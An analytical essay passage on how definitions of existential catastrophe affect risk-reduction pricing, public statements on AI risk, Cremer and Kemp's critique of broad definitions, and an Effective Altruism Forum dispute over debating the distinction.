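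*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* estimates that funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million per basis point of risk reduction, with a range from $1.5 million to $13.2 million. The estimate assumes it would be a good outcome if people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk down to zero. Dividing their total money by the total risk gives the price they could afford per basis point.

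Some published prices are thousands of times higher. Open Philanthropy once used a figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. That seems to be the most we could pay before the money would do more good in global health. A funder that has already decided to reduce existential risk should pay as little as possible for each basis point, even if that is far below this maximum.

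The lower price depends on the definition of existential catastrophe, because a broader definition increases the total risk that the same money has to remove. We can see this in the six futures if we assume that funders have $10 billion. Two projects cost $800 million each. One makes dictatorship less likely, moving two percentage points of probability from that future to the good one. The other builds better institutions, moving five percentage points from mediocre survival to the good future.

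| | Catastrophe means a value of 5 or less | Catastrophe means a value below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk | 20% | 60% |
| Highest price funders can afford per basis point | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| Price of preventing dictatorship | $4 million | $4 million |
| Price of better institutions | No basis points bought | $1.6 million |

Under the narrower definition, better institutions don't reduce existential risk at all, so funders who want to reduce that risk should pay to prevent dictatorship instead. The broader definition reverses this choice. Under either definition, better institutions add more expected value than preventing dictatorship does (1.5 against 1.1).

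If a project improves surviving futures without making any catastrophe less likely, it reduces risk by zero basis points, so its price per basis point is infinite however much good it does. Broadening the definition of existential catastrophe helps only projects that move a future across the new threshold. It also makes the unit less uniform, because a basis point could then represent avoiding either extinction or mediocre survival, which is worth 30. Pricing projects by the expected value they add, as MacAskill and Assadi's grand challenges would require, avoids both problems, but funders would then have to estimate how good each future is as well as how likely it is.

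In a related online discussion, one commenter doubted that we would ever have enough evidence to say whether existential risks other than extinction had fallen this century, because the evidence on lock-in is so poor. The commenter thought it would be better to measure the risk of extinction or of losing a given share of the population, since both are easier to define and perhaps to forecast. But a funder who used only these measures would give no credit for preventing a dictatorship that killed few people, and a lot for preventing disasters from which humanity would recover.

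These prices are probably too uncertain to decide many grants. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* also estimates what AI safety research has cost per basis point so far. It assumes that between 300 and 10,000 people have worked in the field for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and have reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. This gives a price between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, a range far wider than the threefold difference between the definitions in the example. The same work warns that the field might have increased the risk by drawing attention to how powerful AI could be. Evaluators rely more often on expert intuition than on such estimates, and the Long-Term Future Fund tended to spend about an hour on each grant.

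The calculation shows how a definition could change which projects get funded, but not that one has. If definitions do influence grants, they more likely do so through evaluators' intuitions. Evaluators may naturally ask which catastrophe a project prevents, and may not know how to judge an application that doesn't identify one.

### Four public documents

People who write for the public need a term that readers will understand without knowing the philosophy. In its 2023 statement, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund quotes, the Center for AI Safety used "extinction", writing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement gives no probability and doesn't mention humanity's potential, so someone who cares only about people alive today can sign it. The comparison with pandemics and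 nuclear war also makes it easier to accept, since governments already treat both as serious even though humanity would probably survive most of them.

The statement does not specify whose extinction it means. The Survival and Flourishing Fund quotes it to support its warning about AI replacing the human species, and most readers surely take it to mean human extinction. But under the definition of "our" used in the Forum's debate week, AI could kill every human without causing extinction.

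The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in 2022, defines "existential risk" narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could significantly harm human civilisation or set it back worldwide. A permanent dictatorship could therefore qualify as a global catastrophic risk under the Act, but not as an existential one. These definitions let officials classify a threat without deciding what would make the future valuable. However, an official and a philosopher could give very different estimates of "existential risk" even if they agreed about every possible future. In the six-futures example, the official's estimate would be 10%, while a philosopher who included any loss of over half of expected value would say 20%.

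In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement doesn't use the term "existential risk". Its short introduction lists separate concerns, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security, and human extinction. People can support the ban because of any one of these concerns without deciding whether losing our freedom would be as bad as extinction.

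The fourth document is a lecture that the Australian minister Andrew Leigh gave in May 2026, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of our species, with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act". He then cites Ord's estimate that the odds of "such a catastrophe" are one in six over the coming century. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which people might survive. Later Leigh gives the same figure for existential catastrophe, without pointing out the difference. He thanks Ord, among others, for comments on earlier drafts, so an author can evidently confuse the two terms even with expert help.

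The difference matters for one of Leigh's main arguments, that reducing the risk is worth a lot of money even if we ignore future generations. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who starts from what people will pay to reduce their own chance of dying. If someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, for example, economists value a statistical life at $10 million. In some versions of Jones's model, selfish reasons alone justify spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI, and in his main version they justify more than 8%. This kind of argument depends on the probability that people will die. If half of Ord's one in six came from catastrophes that killed nobody, using the full figure would count twice as many deaths as it should.

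Leigh also offers a formula for the welfare of society over time:

W = E ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−ρt</sup> u(c<sub>t</sub>) S<sub>t</sub> dt

Here u(c<sub>t</sub>) is the utility people get from what they consume at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E is the expected value. S<sub>t</sub> is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after it goes extinct. An ordinary disaster reduces consumption for a while, but extinction sets every later term to zero.

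Leigh uses the formula to argue that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as in size. But a permanent dictatorship that reduced everyone's utility by 95% would leave S<sub>t</sub> at 1, so this test would not distinguish it from other disasters. Society would still lose 95% of the welfare it would otherwise have had from then on, nearly as much as from extinction, and no later generation could repair the loss. Leigh partly recognises this when he allows that a catastrophe could belong with extinction if it permanently ruled out recovery. He also warns that a government or company with superintelligent AI could gain so much power that political correction stops working. The lecture therefore covers more than its opening definition does.

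The table shows which outcomes each document covers when it refers to the danger.

| Outcome | Center for AI Safety | US Act's "existential risk" | Future of Life Institute | Leigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship that kills few people | No | No | Yes, as a loss of freedom | As a danger from AI, but not as extinction |
| Comfortable world whose technology never advances | No | No | No | No |

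None of them covers the last outcome, which is also the one people with different values are least likely to agree about. Someone who follows Bostrom might even worry about the Future of Life Institute's ban, because if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban might never end and humanity might never reach technological maturity.

### Borrowed alarm

The broad academic definitions cover some futures in which humanity survives, and this is one of Cremer and Kemp's main complaints. *Democratising Risk* compares a nuclear war that kills everyone with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to put them in the same class.

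Cremer and Kemp trace the problem to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that developing beyond our present biology is valuable). Someone who holds all three will see a permanent halt to technology as an immense loss. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people do, and mention a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group of which total utilitarians are only a part.

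The charge is, in effect, that using the broad definition attaches people's alarm about extinction to a disputed view of what would make the future worthwhile. Most people would want to prevent extinction, whatever their values. Far fewer would agree that a contented society without new technology needs preventing, but one term covers both outcomes, and writers often give a single probability for both. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one in six as the risk of extinction, as Leigh later did. Even if writers don't intend the confusion, it can leave the public more frightened of extinction than the estimate justifies.

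Ord's definition looks more neutral than Bostrom's, since it refers only to humanity's potential and doesn't mention technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp think this is worse in one respect, because readers can at least see the values in Bostrom's version and reject them. They also object to the order of Ord's plan, which is to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out together what humanity's potential is. If we don't yet know what that potential is, it is hard to know what threatens it or when we have made it safe.

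Ord could answer that some losses are clear in advance, because an asteroid that kills everyone would prevent whatever we eventually decide is valuable. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction but expect much more disagreement about everything else. Someone who wants humanity to overcome its biological limits sees slower technological progress as a threat, while others see faster progress as a threat. We can't keep every future open while we reflect, because protecting one may mean giving up another.

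They therefore propose dividing the field into four subjects. Two are mainly scientific: what could cause global catastrophes, and what could cause human extinction. The other two are mainly ethical: how bad extinction would be, and which kinds of society would be good or bad in the long run. Scientists would then not need to agree on what would make the future good before estimating the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* repeats the proposal and adds that any definition based on lost value ties the field to a particular group's values.

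The usual reply is that a definition limited to extinction leaves out outcomes that are just as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this point with Example A, which describes a totalitarian regime. You don't have to be a transhumanist or a utilitarian to consider that regime a catastrophe. People who value freedom, equality or virtue would have at least as much reason to want to prevent it.

Leaving such outcomes out could also lead to bad policy. Cremer and Kemp worry about Bostrom's discussion of using extreme surveillance and policing to stop anyone from destroying the world, since an authoritarian government could take over the system. If surveillance reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point but increased the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three, a researcher who measured only extinction would report an improvement. A researcher using a broad definition would count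 both effects. Cremer and Kemp would assign the second effect to the study of the ethics of different societies, but they agree that researchers need some of that ethics to judge whether a safety measure is proportionate. Under either definition, someone has to weigh the two effects before a government acts.

The charge is most convincing against definitions that include comfortable stagnation, and least convincing against those that add only misery and oppression to extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest in a footnote starting with dystopias that we should avoid under most theories of value. A definition limited to extinction and those dystopias would still depend on values, but ones that most people share. It would leave out mediocre and disappointing futures, because how bad those are depends much more on what we think we could have had instead.

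More careful word choice could avoid some of the confusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do. It works for a campaign to deflect asteroids, but not for Ord's one in six or for a survey about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which both include outcomes short of extinction. Leigh chose the clearer term, as they advise, but applied it to a figure for existential risk.

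### Whether to debate the distinction in public

In 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum objected to holding a debate week on extinction and the value of surviving futures. The member had liked earlier debate weeks but thought this one might do more harm than good. The member argued that few projects predictably help with only one side of the question, so answering it would rarely change what anyone did. Outsiders would also see people apparently weighing human extinction against other benefits, which would make those people look out of touch with more than 95% of those trying to do good. The member preferred to win wider support for preventing existential risk "broadly construed", since most of that work makes extinction less likely and surviving futures better.

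Someone replied that effective altruists had made some of their greatest contributions by taking strange questions seriously, and gave AI safety as an example. The same person added that the community probably isn't right for people who are put off by discussing extinction or incredibly good futures.

The original critic replied that anyone should be free to discuss the question, but that giving it a debate week would show outsiders that the community thought it was among the topics most worth discussing. The critic compared this to spending a week on how much weight to give each animal's welfare when the time could go on raising more money for animals. AI safety had also seemed strange, the critic argued, but it could win support from many people outside the community, whereas this question could affect only a few funders who already shared the community's outlook. The critic had spent a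 decade in the movement and found the choice of topic alienating at a time of political crisis in the United States and severe damage to its foreign aid agency.

The person who first replied thought the critic was making several separate claims. They sympathised with the claim that other subjects were more urgent, but doubted that the topic or its timing would drive people away. Another suggestion was to leave public outreach to other organisations with their own names, and to keep the Forum for people who enjoy arguing from first principles. The critic doubted that outsiders would notice the division, because the other organisations have no comparable forum and people would still treat this one as representing the whole movement.

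Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the debate week had put anyone off, and a small online event may have gone unnoticed. The claim about funders is easier to check against what happened next. EA Funds credited the debate weeks the following year, so such discussions can influence a budget. But the fund in question was run by effective altruists and had about $1 million to start with, and only a small minority of its grants were expected to go to flourishing futures and digital sentience. That is close to the limited effect the critic had predicted.
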